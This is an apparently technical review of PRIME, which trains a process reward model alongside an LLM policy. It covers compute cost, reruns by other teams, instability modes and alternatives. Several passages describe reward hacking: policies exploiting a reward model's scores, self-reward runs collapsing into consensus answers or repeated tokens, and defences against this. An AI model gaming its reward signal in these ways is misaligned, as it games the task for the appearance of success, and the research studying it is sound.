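The two advantages differ by the same amount for every token. In the earlier four-token example, the rewards are 0.02, −0.03, 0.05 and 0.01, and the label is 1. The advantages are 1.05, 1.03, 1.06 and 1.01 when these values are used as rewards, and 1.00, 0.98, 1.01 and 0.96 when they are used as a baseline. The difference is always 0.05, the score of the whole response, so both versions rank the tokens identically.

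After 240 steps, REINFORCE averaged 36.0% alone, 36.6% with the PRM as the baseline, and 37.8% with the PRM as a reward. Of the 1.8 points gained, 1.2 came with a term that does not distinguish good steps from bad ones. Much of the benefit that Cui and colleagues attribute to dense rewards may therefore come from a second, learned outcome reward.

That reward could help REINFORCE by making the tokens of wrong responses less likely. Plain REINFORCE does not update on wrong responses, but a PRM gives most of them negative scores. RLOO's baseline already penalizes wrong responses, so this effect cannot explain RLOO's gain, which was larger.

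The two uses also train the policy to maximise different things. The baseline $v_{t-1}$ depends only on the tokens before $t$, so on average it leaves the gradient unchanged, and the policy still maximises the verified outcome, however poor the PRM is. Adding $r(y)$ puts the PRM's score into the objective, where the policy can exploit it. The post-training survey by Wang and colleagues describes the related danger that summing future process rewards accumulates the PRM's errors. A PRM is therefore much harder to exploit when used as a baseline, and the extra 1.2 points from adding $r(y)$ come with a greater risk of exploitation.

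The comparison was also unfair to the baseline. The running sum becomes a probability only after a sigmoid is applied, while the label is 0 or 1. If a correct response has a running score of 2.0 near its end, a sensible baseline would be the predicted success rate, 0.88. Subtracting 2.0 instead gives the remaining tokens an advantage of −1, so training makes the end of a correct solution less likely. This averages out over many rollouts but adds noise. Cui and colleagues did not report a version that applied the sigmoid first.

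Gao, Chen and colleagues combine the two ideas by training their PRM on the outcome label at every token, like a value model, and using the changes in its running score as rewards. With GRPO, this beat outcome rewards alone by 0.1 to 2.8 points on all four of their models, although they also changed how the PRM's updates handle unbalanced labels.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of token-level credit. A run that gave every token the same advantage, $\ell + r(y)$, would isolate it. If that run matched the 37.8%, dividing the reward among the tokens would have added nothing under REINFORCE.

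## Sample efficiency gained and computing time spent

Updating the process reward model (PRM) alongside the policy can reduce the number of rollouts needed and still take longer, because every iteration also has to run and train the PRM. *Sample efficiency* is how much a policy improves per rollout or training step, but developers pay for GPU hours. Cui and colleagues measured PRIME's gains in training steps, and other teams later measured how long it takes to run.

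### The gains in the original experiments

Cui and colleagues trained one policy with PRIME and another with RLOO on outcome rewards alone. They compared training reward, the average outcome label of each policy's newest rollouts. PRIME matched RLOO's training reward in 40% of the steps, so the paper reports 2.5 times the sample efficiency. RLOO ran for 240 steps, so PRIME needed about 96. At 1,024 rollouts per step, PRIME needed about 98,000 rollouts instead of 246,000.

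PRIME's final training reward was also 6.9% higher, though the paper doesn't specify whether this gain is relative or in percentage points. The plotted rewards lie between about 0.36 and 0.50, so a relative gain would be roughly 0.03.

Training reward is a poor measure when a policy sees the same problems many times and can memorise them. That risk is small here, because PRIME's main run used each problem about once. But the reward covers only the training mix of problems, and the test benchmarks show a smaller saving:

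| Policy | Training steps | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0 | 28.8% |
| RLOO, outcome rewards only | 240 | 36.9% |
| PRIME | 80 | 36.8% |
| PRIME | 160 | 36.5% |
| PRIME | 240 | 41.0% |
| PRIME | 320 | 41.7% |
| PRIME | 592 | 43.9% |

At 240 steps PRIME led RLOO by 4.1 points, or by 2.9 if RLOO's true average is 38.1%, the average of its seven printed scores. PRIME passed 38.1% somewhere between steps 160 and 240. If its accuracy rose steadily between those checkpoints, it reached 38.1% around step 190, which saves about a fifth of the steps instead of three fifths. This estimate is rough because PRIME's accuracy had not improved between steps 80 and 160.

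The PRIME paper's abstract reports a gain of 15.1 points from the SFT model to the final policy after 592 steps. RLOO on outcome rewards alone gained 8.1 points over the same SFT model in 240 steps, or 9.3 with the corrected average. Most of PRIME's gain in its first 240 steps would therefore have come without a PRM. PRIME gained another 2.9 points between steps 240 and 592, but RLOO stopped at 240, so it is unclear how much of that came from process rewards and how much from longer training. The PRIME README reports a larger gain, 16.7 points, for the five maths benchmarks alone.

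Two other comparisons in the paper concern PRIME's efficiency, but neither isolates the effect of the PRM. The final policy beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which Qwen's developers trained from the same base model, on six of the seven benchmarks. It trailed slightly on MATH-500, with 79.2% against 79.8%, although the abstract says it won on all seven. Cui and colleagues stress that they used only 10% of Qwen's data. That is true of supervised fine-tuning, where they used 230,000 examples against 2.5 million, but in reinforcement learning they used about 600,000 rollouts against 2.1 million, or 28%. The two training recipes differ in so many ways that the result is weak evidence about process rewards.

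PRIME was also run directly on base models, without supervised fine-tuning. The 7-billion-parameter policy overtook the corresponding instruct model within 32 steps, and a 32-billion-parameter policy did so within 16. The paper concludes that larger models benefit more, but it includes no outcome-only training from these base models, so the speed could come from the starting models instead of the process reward model.

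### What the benchmarks can resolve

Each additional AIME 2024 problem solved raises the AIME score by 3.3 points. The seven-benchmark average weights all benchmarks equally, so one AIME problem counts as much as about 17 MATH-500 problems. PRIME's policy solved 6, 4, 6, 5 and 8 AIME problems at its five checkpoints. Its rise from 20.0% at step 240 to 26.7% at step 592 is a gain of two problems.

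To estimate roughly how large a lead could be luck, suppose that on a quarter of the problems in every benchmark, one policy succeeds and the other fails. The difference between their average scores then has a standard error of about 1.8 points, mostly from AIME and from AMC, a set of 83 easier competition problems. A lead of 2.9 points is about 1.7 standard errors and could easily be luck, while a lead of 4.1 points is about 2.3 standard errors and probably isn't.

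The pattern across benchmarks is stronger evidence for PRIME than the average is. At step 240, PRIME tied with RLOO on AIME and led on the other six benchmarks. Its lead on MATH-500 was 5.0 percentage points, or 25 problems.

This calculation covers only the luck of which problems are in the benchmarks, and differences between training seeds add to it.

### Reruns by other teams

Three teams have rerun PRIME as a baseline for their own methods. *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* compared it with SPRO, which gets process rewards from the policy itself. Wu and colleagues compared it with rePIRL, which learns a PRM from expert solutions, and Liu, Wang and colleagues compared it with iStar.

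| Rerun | Task | Outcome rewards only | PRIME | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPRO, Qwen-based 7B | Maths and coding | 32.3% (GRPO) | 33.4% | +1.1 |
| SPRO, Llama 3.1 8B | Maths and coding | 21.0% (GRPO) | 20.9% | −0.1 |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5 3B | Maths | 31.7% (RLOO) | 29.9% | −1.8 |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5 3B | Coding | 24.1% (RLOO) | 25.2% | +1.1 |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | Maths | 38.4% (RLOO) | 39.3% | +0.9 |
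| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | Coding | 35.5% (RLOO) | 31.1% | −4.4 |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | WebShop | 77.4% (RLOO) | 81.5% | +4.1 |

The SPRO rerun on the Qwen-based model is the closest to a replication. It used the same SFT model, training problems and seven benchmarks, and ran for 432 steps. PRIME improved on the SFT model by 5.8 points, compared with 12.9 points after 320 steps in the original. GRPO also improved less, by 4.6 points, compared with 7.3 after 240 steps in Cui and colleagues' run, so the cause probably isn't specific to PRIME. The SPRO team started the learning rate at 10⁻⁶ and let it decay, while Cui and colleagues kept the policy's learning rate at 5 × 10⁻⁷ throughout.

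Evaluation differed too. The SFT model had the same weights in both papers, yet its Minerva Math score fell from 32.7% in the original to 21.7% in the rerun, while its AMC score rose from 30.1% to 37.3%. Scores are therefore comparable only within the same paper.

In another test on four maths and two coding sets, the SPRO paper reports the highest accuracy each method reached during training. PRIME averaged 36.0% and GRPO 34.2%. PRIME led on all four maths sets but trailed on both coding sets, by 2.5 and 3.3 points. The Llama run is less informative because the model scored 20.4% before training and neither method changed that by more than 0.6 points in 224 steps.

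Wu and colleagues report inconsistent scores for the same comparison, which shows how uncertain such numbers are. Their main table gives the 3-billion-parameter RLOO policy 63.6% on MATH-500, but a later table gives it 60.1%. The five maths scores in the later table average 30.7%, although the printed average is still 31.7%. On average, PRIME trails RLOO by 1.8 points using the first set of scores and by 0.8 using the second.

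The maths tests were also repeated with 16 sampled answers per problem. The main tests used one answer per problem, generated by choosing the most probable token at each step. With 16 answers, PRIME's deficit on the smaller model shrank from 1.8 points to 1.0, and its lead on the larger one shrank from 0.9 to 0.2. The smaller gaps are more reliable because averaging over 16 answers removes much of the luck in a single answer.

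The drop in coding on the 4-billion-parameter model is harder to explain as noise. With PRIME, the model scored 31.1%, down from 34.0% before training. Its LiveCodeBench score fell from 27.0% to 19.0%, while RLOO's fell only to 24.9%.

These short runs used only 56,000 rollouts per subject, less than a quarter of what Cui and colleagues used in 240 steps.

Of the three teams, only Liu, Wang and colleagues report several seeds for PRIME. On WebShop, the spread across seeds was 1.8 points for PRIME and 1.1 for RLOO, and GRPO reached 80.1 ± 1.7%. PRIME's lead over RLOO is larger than the spread between seeds, but its lead over GRPO is not. So whether PRIME seems to help can depend on which outcome-only method it is compared with.

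Differences in tuning probably explain part of the disagreement. A team chooses settings that suit its own method and usually runs rivals with their published defaults, as Wu and colleagues did where defaults existed. This is more likely to disadvantage PRIME than RLOO, because PRIME has a second learning rate, a reward scale and an unweighted sum of two advantages to get right. The same bias may have favoured PRIME in the original paper, where RLOO was the baseline.

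The differences in maths, or in maths and coding combined, show no clear trend with model size. They are −1.8, +0.9, +1.1 and −0.1 points for models with 3, 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters, respectively.

Far more seeds would help. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) used 12 to 36 seeds per setting to compare outcome-only GRPO with a version that filters candidate responses using a critic's dense scores. It also gave both methods the same computing budget, which none of the PRIME reruns did.

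### Memory for up to three models

Outcome-only RLOO without a KL penalty uses one language model. PRIME in its default form uses three and trains two of them. Training a model requires storing a gradient and two running averages for each weight, in addition to the weight itself. At four bytes per number, that is 16 bytes per weight, or 112 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters. A frozen copy stored at two bytes per weight takes 14 GB.

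| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory at 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO or GRPO, outcome rewards only | Policy | None | 112 GB |
| PPO with a critic of the same size | Policy, critic | None | 224 GB |
| PRIME with the policy as reference | Policy, PRM | None | 224 GB |
| PRIME with the SFT model as reference | Policy, PRM | SFT model | 238 GB |

PRIME's overhead depends on the method it is compared with. Against PPO, PRIME adds only the frozen reference model, and Cui and colleagues argue that dropping the critic can offset the overhead of the PRM. They also write that an implicit PRM adds no more overhead than a traditional outcome reward model. But most reasoning runs use a rule-based verifier, which needs no GPU memory, and PRIME uses roughly twice as much GPU memory as those runs.

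Eight 80 GB GPUs can hold 238 GB, but the rollout software and the intermediate results that training stores for computing gradients also need memory. According to the SPRO paper, loading the extra model limits the batch size and substantially lowers throughput.

Dropping the reference model saves memory. Yuan and colleagues found that they could leave it out when scoring responses without losing accuracy on the models and tasks they tried. They tested this by choosing among finished responses, and it looks riskier in reinforcement learning. Without the reference model's probability in the denominator, a token to which the PRM gives a probability of 0.6 receives a reward of −0.026 from the first iteration, and no token's reward can exceed zero. The policy would then gain by writing the text to which the PRM gives the highest probability, before the PRM had learned anything about correctness.

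A smaller PRM is another option. Wu and colleagues tested this in rePIRL, which also trains its PRM alongside the policy. With a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, the 3-billion-parameter policy's maths accuracy fell from 33.5% to 31.8%. With a 1.7-billion-parameter PRM, the 4-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell from 41.6% to 38.7%. RLOO without any PRM scored 31.7% and 38.4%, so the smaller PRMs lost nearly all of the gain from using a PRM.

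### Time per training step

Two teams have timed PRIME against outcome-only training. For comparison, Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, timed a fixed PRM.

| Timing | Policy | Without a PRM | With a PRM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPRO, joint updating | 7 billion | 272 seconds per step | 1,068 seconds per step | 3.9 |
| Wu and colleagues, joint updating | 3 billion | 9 hours per run | 14.6 hours per run | 1.6 |
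| Ding and colleagues, fixed PRM | 1.5 billion | 46.8 seconds per step | 80.8 seconds per step | 1.7 |

The SPRO team also broke its figures down by stage:

| Stage | GRPO | PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling rollouts | 195.7 s | 210.8 s |
| Rewards and advantages | 0.07 s | 475.1 s |
| Parameter update | 76.4 s | 381.9 s |

Sampling took about the same time for PRIME and GRPO, which fits their similar response lengths. After training, responses to the five maths benchmarks averaged about 1,290 tokens for PRIME and 1,330 for GRPO. Nearly all of PRIME's extra 796 seconds came after sampling.

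That is much more than training and running the PRM should take. GRPO's update runs a 7-billion-parameter model forwards and backwards over the rollouts in 76 seconds. Training a PRM of the same size should take about as long, and scoring the rollouts with the PRM and the reference model would add perhaps 50 seconds. This would bring a step to about 400 seconds, 1.5 times GRPO's. The remaining 670 seconds probably come from fitting the models onto the GPUs, for example by processing fewer responses at a time or moving models in and out of GPU memory.

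The total times are more trustworthy than the times for each stage. SPRO's own method also has to run the reference model on every rollout, but the table lists only 0.20 seconds for its rewards and advantages, so the time for that pass must be counted under another stage.

Wu and colleagues' ratio of 1.6 is close to the estimate of 1.5. Both teams used veRL, which has included PRIME since March 2025, so the framework alone doesn't account for the difference. Wu and colleagues' models were less than half the size, and their GPUs were newer, which makes it easier to keep all three models loaded.

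The RLOO baseline was also slow. With 128 problems per batch, two passes over 7,000 problems take about 110 iterations, so RLOO's 9 hours come to nearly 300 seconds per iteration. SPRO's GRPO run took less time per iteration with a policy more than twice as large. The RLOO run processed responses one at a time during updates, while the SPRO run used groups of 16. Any fixed overhead is a smaller fraction of a slow baseline's running time.

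A fixed PRM also adds computing time. Ding and colleagues ran theirs, a model with 7 billion parameters, on eight extra GPUs, which are not counted in the ratio of 1.7. With all 16 GPUs counted, a step took 3.5 times as much GPU time as a GRPO step. When three training runs shared the PRM's GPUs, the step time rose only from 80.8 to 84.0 seconds, so those GPUs must have been idle for much of the time with a single run. Sharing lowered each run's GPU time per step to 2.4 times that of GRPO.

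Fixed PRMs also require computation before reinforcement learning starts. Training EurusPRM took half a million extra responses, about as many as PRIME samples in 490 steps.

Scoring can take little computing time with a suitable implementation. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, scoring 24 candidates took one extra pass over the text per iteration. Training time changed by −5% to +17% across nine settings. Reductions were possible because the two methods produced responses of different lengths and completed different numbers of iterations.

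### The break-even point

If PRIME needs a fraction $s$ of the outcome-only steps to reach the same result, and each step takes $c$ times as long, its relative computing time is

$$\frac{\text{time with joint updating}}{\text{time without}} = s \times c$$

Joint updating saves time only if $c < 1/s$. With PRIME's figure of $s = 0.4$, it breaks even when a step takes 2.5 times as long. The two measured overheads fall on either side of that point:

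| Steps needed, relative to RLOO | At 1.6 times the cost per step | At 3.9 times the cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40, from training reward | 0.65 | 1.6 |
| 0.78, from test accuracy (rough) | 1.3 | 3.1 |

At the SPRO team's speed, 240 GRPO steps take about 18 hours and 96 PRIME steps take about 28. At Wu and colleagues' ratio, the 96 PRIME steps would take about 12 hours. If PRIME saves only a fifth of the steps, as test accuracy suggests, it takes longer than GRPO at either overhead.

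These products combine one team's saving in samples with another team's figure for computing time, and PRIME did worse in the runs that the other teams timed. In Wu and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter maths run, PRIME took 14.6 hours to reach 29.9%, while RLOO took 9 hours to reach 31.7%. The 0.65 in the table uses the computing-time figure from this experiment, but the experiment did not produce that result.

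The SPRO paper reports that its method needed 29% of GRPO's GPU hours and 15% of PRIME's to reach equivalent accuracy. If both percentages refer to the same accuracy, PRIME needed about 1.9 times as many GPU hours as GRPO. This ratio is close to the 1.6 in the table and implies that PRIME saved about half the steps in those runs.

Comparing methods at equal steps also ignores what the faster method could do with the extra time. At the SPRO team's speeds, GRPO could take about 940 steps in the time PRIME takes 240. The training set has about 150,000 problems, so GRPO would start repeating them after about 590 steps. A developer could instead use the time to generate nearly 16 rollouts per problem, which would make the leave-one-out baseline less noisy and find more correct solutions to hard problems. None of the published comparisons gives outcome-only training this extra time.

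Joint updating looks better when rollouts are slow for reasons unrelated to the language model, such as an agent waiting for a website or simulator, or a program running through a long series of tests. This waiting lengthens every method's steps but doesn't add to the PRM's computation. With the SPRO team's overhead of 796 seconds and 60% fewer steps, PRIME would break even if each step included about 260 seconds of such waiting. Longer responses don't have the same benefit, because the PRM has to process every extra token too.

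## How joint training becomes unstable

Joint updating makes the PRM and the policy depend on each other, so an error in one can spread to the other and come back larger. *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) defines stable training as steady improvement in reward and benchmark scores, with no abrupt shifts in internal measures such as entropy. Joint training can fail to meet this definition in several ways, most of which are visible in the training logs.

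### A reward that keeps moving

In outcome-only training, a correct answer gets the same reward at every iteration. When the PRM is updated along with the policy, the same sentence can get a positive reward at one iteration and a negative one ten iterations later. Some of this change is useful, because the PRM should follow the policy's changing success rate, but the rest comes from chance patterns in small batches.

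In this invented example, each batch has 50 correct and 50 wrong rollouts, and the phrase "Let us double-check" has no effect on success. By chance, the phrase first appears in six correct rollouts and no wrong ones. The counts below are assumptions. The rewards follow from the PRM's cross-entropy loss if only the phrase affects the scores and the PRM learns unrealistically fast.

| Iteration | Correct rollouts with the phrase | Wrong rollouts with the phrase | Reward for the phrase |
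|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | +0.30 |
| 3 | 20 | 18 | +0.47 |
| 4 | 25 | 27 | +0.13 |
| 5 | 26 | 30 | −0.14 |

At iteration 1 the phrase becomes more likely only because the outcome term favours the six rollouts that contain it. The PRM then learns the same coincidence and adds its own reward for the phrase. By iteration 3 the phrase is nearly as common in wrong rollouts as in correct ones, yet it receives its highest reward. The PRM scores the wrong rollouts that contain it too highly, so the loss lowers the phrase's reward, and by iteration 5 that reward discourages the policy from using it.

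A fixed PRM with the same error would have rewarded the phrase for the rest of the run, so the correction is an advantage of updating. But at iterations 3 and 4 the policy was still learning a habit that the data no longer supported. PRM updates are much smaller in practice, so a cycle like this could last tens of iterations.

Implicit PRMs may be especially prone to this problem because their rewards depend on exact wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared them with explicit reward models, which compute a score from the language model's internal representation of the text. They trained both kinds to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both ranked the original responses perfectly, but on paraphrases the explicit models scored 100% and the implicit ones about 2%, far worse than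 guessing.

This happens because a language model's next-token probabilities must add up to one. Raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of its synonyms, so an implicit PRM can penalise a policy for changing its wording. A test on eight hand-written responses is extreme. With larger datasets, implicit models were still less robust than explicit ones to paraphrase and translation, but they matched or outperformed them when the subject changed.

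To check whether the PRM's rewards are shifting, developers can save a few hundred rollouts and rescore them every ten iterations or so. If the PRM keeps changing how it ranks the steps while the policy's success rate barely moves, the rewards are mostly noise. Larger batches reduce chance correlations, and rewarding whole steps averages out some of the noise in single tokens. Updating the PRM more slowly also helps, but it then goes out of date more easily. Wu and colleagues set their PRM's learning rate to about a seventeenth of the policy's and multiply its rewards by 0.05 or 0.1 before adding them to the outcome reward. PRIME does neither, although the two PRMs use different losses, so their learning rates are not directly comparable.

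### Too few right or wrong answers

Without a filter like PRIME's, a PRM can predict outcomes well while learning little about the reasoning. If 92% of rollouts are wrong, predicting an 8% success rate for every response lowers the average loss from 0.69 to 0.28. When nearly every rollout is correct, predicting success for every response works just as well.

In the main Llama 3.2-1B runs by Gao, Chen and colleagues, fewer than 8% of the training rollouts were correct. They compared a frozen reward model with one that they updated without correcting for this imbalance. The updated model's accuracy quickly fell towards chance, and the policy trained with it did worse than the one trained with the frozen model. Their reward model has a different loss from PRIME's, but the result shows that updating a reward model without correcting for imbalance can be worse than leaving it frozen.

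The first of the two remedies tested adds the log-odds of the problem's success rate to the PRM's score. If one of four rollouts is correct, a response with a score of zero then has a predicted success rate of 25% instead of 50%. The loss pushes up the tokens of the correct rollout with a weight of 0.75 and pushes down those of each wrong one with a weight of 0.25, so the pushes cancel in any opening that all four share.

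The second remedy multiplies each rollout's loss by the share of rollouts with the opposite label, which is 0.75 for the correct rollout and 0.25 for each wrong one. Used alone, this weighting also makes the pushes cancel. With both remedies, the correct rollout's push is three times as strong as the combined push of the three wrong ones. These figures leave out a margin in the loss and assume scores near zero. Either remedy alone stabilised the Llama run, and the combination worked best. On Qwen3-0.6B, using both raised the policy's average accuracy from 15.4% to 16.7%.

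PRIME's accuracy filter avoids extreme imbalance but can leave little to train on. If the policy solves every problem 5% of the time, only about 47 of 256 problems pass. As a simple fix, the SPRO paper describes sampling twice as many problems as the batch needs and giving priority to those within the filter's range. Developers should therefore log the share of problems that pass the filter and the share of correct labels among the remaining rollouts.

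### Loss of diversity

*Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Reinforcement learning usually lowers the policy's entropy, because it concentrates probability on whatever has worked. For example, two options with probabilities of 90% and 10% have an entropy of 0.33, which falls to 0.06 at 99% and 1%. In *entropy collapse*, the policy's choices become nearly deterministic and exploration ends. The rollouts for a problem then look alike and usually get the same label, which leaves no advantage for training the policy and no contrasting examples for training the PRM.

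Two papers disagree about whether PRIME causes this. The SPRO paper plots the policy's entropy during training with a 7-billion-parameter model and reports that it collapsed under PRIME but stayed higher under SPRO. The text gives no values for the curve. All the methods used the same small entropy bonus, with a coefficient of 0.001.

Wu and colleagues, by contrast, mark PRIME as free of entropy collapse in a table comparing methods, but they report entropy values only for other methods. On maths with a 4-billion-parameter model, entropy fell from about 0.80 to 0.11 with rePIRL, 0.12 with RLOO and 0.028 with Intuitor, which rewards the policy's own confidence. Only the SPRO paper measured PRIME's entropy, so its evidence deserves more weight, although it proposes a rival method.

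There is also no agreed entropy threshold for "collapse". *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which trains data-analysis agents, uses the word for a run trained only on outcome rewards, in which entropy fell to about 0.12 and reward stopped rising. Wu and colleagues treat the same entropy as healthy. In *JustRL* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model's entropy stayed between 1.0 and 1.6 late in a run of 4,000 steps. It is therefore best to compare a policy's entropy with its own starting value.

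Process rewards do not always reduce diversity. In the data-analysis experiment, adding them kept entropy at around 0.18 while the reward continued to rise. Entropy can also collapse without a PRM. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the clipping threshold, the number of off-policy updates and the diversity of the training data influence entropy collapse in training on verifiable rewards. PRIME takes four gradient steps on each batch, so taking fewer is an obvious thing to try.

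Another option is to raise the upper clipping limit, which *JustRL* credits for its steady entropy. With the usual limit of 20%, clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability from 1% to more than 1.2% in one iteration, so rare but useful tokens become more likely only slowly. The starting model matters too. In *Ring-lite* (2025), models with more epochs of supervised fine-tuning had lower entropy, and their rewards collapsed earlier in reinforcement learning.

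When Cui and colleagues trained from a 7-billion-parameter base model, its fast early gains levelled off after about 50 steps, or roughly 51,000 rollouts at PRIME's usual batch size. They suggest that falling response diversity may be the cause and leave the question to future work. The base model may also have gained quickly by learning the answer format and then run out of easy improvements. Without an outcome-only run for comparison, it is unclear whether the PRM contributed to the plateau.

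### When the PRM penalises good reasoning

Joint training can resemble a generative adversarial network, in which one model produces samples and another learns to tell them from real data. rePIRL is close to this design. Its PRM learns to score solutions from an expert model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, higher than the policy's own. Wu and colleagues prove that this objective is equivalent to training a classifier to separate expert text from policy text.

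The difficulty is that the policy also writes correct solutions. If the PRM treats all of the policy's text as bad, it penalises sound reasoning because of who wrote it, and this happens more often as the policy improves. Wu and colleagues saw instability in early experiments. To reduce it, they treated the policy's correct responses as extra expert data and kept only its failed responses as negative examples. Their appendix compares the two versions on a 3-billion-parameter policy:

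| Benchmark | Correct responses treated as expert data | Without this step |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 62.4% | 61.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| Minerva Math | 27.2% | 31.6% |
| AMC | 38.5% | 34.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 29.3% | 27.6% |
| Average | 33.5% | 31.7% |

The step lowered the Minerva Math score by 4.4 points, although the paper says it helps on every benchmark. Two AIME problems account for most of the average gain, which shrinks to 0.5 points without AIME. The table shows only final accuracy, so it is indirect evidence about stability. Still, without the step rePIRL scored 31.7% in maths, the same as RLOO without any PRM, so its whole advantage over RLOO there depended on this step.

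PRIME avoids this conflict because a verifier assigns its labels, regardless of who wrote the text. A milder cycle is still possible, in which the policy finds wrong solutions that the PRM overrates, the PRM learns to score them lower, and the policy finds others. In the logs, the process reward would repeatedly rise and fall while verified accuracy stayed flat.

The main safeguard is to keep the verified outcome reward in the policy's advantage. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with three different PRMs and no answer labels. Accuracy started at about 53% and collapsed within 30 to 40 steps in every run, falling to 2.2% in one and to zero in the other two. Ding and colleagues suggest that process-only training collapses because the rewards fluctuate within a response, which gives its tokens conflicting advantages.

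rePIRL is a partial exception. When Wu and colleagues removed the outcome reward and trained the policy on the PRM's scores alone, accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 13.6 points over the starting model. But in their algorithm the outcome labels also decide which rollouts the PRM treats as expert data. Verified labels may therefore be able to steady the loop through the PRM's training as well as through the policy's reward.

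### The policy as its own reward model

In SPRO, the policy takes the PRM's place in the log ratio, so a token's reward rises as the policy becomes more likely to choose it, whether or not the token is correct. If the SFT model gives a token a probability of 0.60 and $\beta$ is 0.05, the token's reward is 0.008 when the policy's probability reaches 0.70 and 0.020 when it reaches 0.90. Only the outcome term counteracts this effect when the policy comes to favor wrong tokens.

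SPRO makes two corrections to PRIME's way of computing advantages. It credits each token with the running sum of log ratios up to that point. It then compares this sum only with those of the other rollouts at the same position. The SPRO paper tested the effect of removing them, starting from a model with 22.7% accuracy:

| Version | Step 120 | Step 160 | Step 400 | Step 412 | Step 596 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
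| Neither correction | 35.6% | 11.4% | – | – | – |
| Running sum only | 33.8% | 35.8% | 38.4% | 11.1% | – |
| Both corrections | 33.8% | 35.4% | 38.7% | 38.5% | 39.9% |

Both failed runs ended at about half the starting accuracy, and entropy and response length behaved erratically. The running sum delayed the collapse by about 250 steps, but then accuracy fell by 27 points in 12 steps.

The second correction may matter because of response length. Suppose the running sum climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over a response. If each token is compared with the average over all positions, 0.5, late tokens score above average merely because they come late, so the policy gains by writing more. Comparing tokens at the same position removes this incentive, and a rollout longer than all the others gets a process advantage of zero for its extra tokens.

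Other rewards based on the policy's own signals fail in similar ways. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a reward for agreeing with the majority answer quickly reached its maximum while responses shrank, and in one case the policy reasoned correctly but answered "0" to match the consensus. A reward based on entropy led the policy to repeat a few tokens until it hit the length limit. These results concern self-reward, so they apply less to PRIME, whose PRM is a separate model that learns from verified labels.

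### Errors that updating cannot correct

A PRM trained on outcome labels cannot penalise bad reasoning that reliably reaches the right answer. Errors that cancel by luck are a smaller problem, because the same errors usually lead to wrong answers in other rollouts. But suppose guessing a pattern from small cases succeeds 70% of the time and a proper derivation only 60%. An accurate PRM will then score the guess higher, and more updates will only reinforce this. Updating could also erase what a PRM had learned from human step labels, because outcome labels would reward flawed steps that lead to correct answers.

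The PRM also inherits the verifier's mistakes. If the verifier accepts "1/2" but rejects "0.5", the PRM learns to penalise steps that lead to decimals, even in problems where the verifier would accept a decimal. Consistent mistakes like this teach the policy a false rule, while random ones mostly weaken the signal.

The usual measures (paired accuracy, calibration and training reward) would miss both problems because they all rely on the same verifier. Developers need to read a sample of the rollouts the verifier accepted, or have a person or a stronger model check their steps. They should also read some of the rejected rollouts, in case the answers were right.

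### What to log

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), which studies rewards for shorter reasoning, defines a run as collapsed when accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more and average reasoning length falls below a limit for the task, such as 500 tokens on MATH-500. This definition is useful for classifying finished runs but too slow to stop a run that can fail in 12 steps. The thresholds below are meant as early warnings.

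| Quantity | Cause for concern | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Verified accuracy on held-out problems | 5 points below its peak at two checks in a row | Judgement |
| PRM's paired accuracy on new rollouts, before it trains on them | Below 55%, or falling at three checks in a row | Judgement; chance is 50% |
| Share of correct labels in the PRM's batch | Below 20% or above 80% | Judgement; PRIME uses these limits for single problems |
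| Share of problems that pass the filter | Below 25% | Judgement |
| Policy entropy | Below 10% of its starting value | Judgement; in Wu and colleagues' runs, RLOO kept 15% and Intuitor 3.5% |
| Average response length | A change of more than half within 25 iterations | Judgement |
| Step rewards on saved rollouts | Correlation below 0.5 between scores ten iterations apart | Judgement |

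## Other ways to handle a changing policy

Joint updating keeps the reward model current as the policy changes, but it requires training a second model and can become unstable in the ways just described. Developers can instead update the reward model on different data, keep it fixed and limit the harm it does, or train without one.

### Updating on labels the checker gets right

PRIME trains its PRM on every label the verifier produces, including the wrong ones. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, measured how often a rule-based maths checker, Math-Verify, makes mistakes on a benchmark of 1,098 responses:

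| | Math-Verify accepts | Math-Verify rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Response is correct | 345 | 204 |
| Response is wrong | 15 | 534 |

*Precision* is the share of accepted responses that are correct, here 345 of 360, or 96%. *Recall* is the share of correct responses that the checker accepts, here 345 of 549, or 63%. Acceptances are much more reliable than rejections, because 204 of the 738 rejected responses (28%) were correct. The checker rejected most of these because it could not read the answer's format.

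Cooper uses the checker mainly to find positive examples. Its reward model, VerifyRM, is an ORM with 1.5 billion parameters that reads the problem, the known answer and the response. The policy writes 16 responses per problem, and GRPO trains it on VerifyRM's scores alone. For each problem, Cooper then picks one response that Math-Verify accepted and has an assistant model rewrite it so that it ends in a wrong answer. If Math-Verify still accepts the rewritten version, the assistant tries again. VerifyRM's loss on each pair is

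$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\bigl(R(\text{original}) - R(\text{rewritten})\bigr)$$

where $R$ is its score.

A rejection is better evidence of a wrong answer here than usual, because the assistant has deliberately changed an answer that the checker could read. The pairs may also make VerifyRM harder to exploit. If the rewritten response keeps most of the original's wording, a stylistic habit that raises VerifyRM's score appears in both responses, so only the answer distinguishes them.

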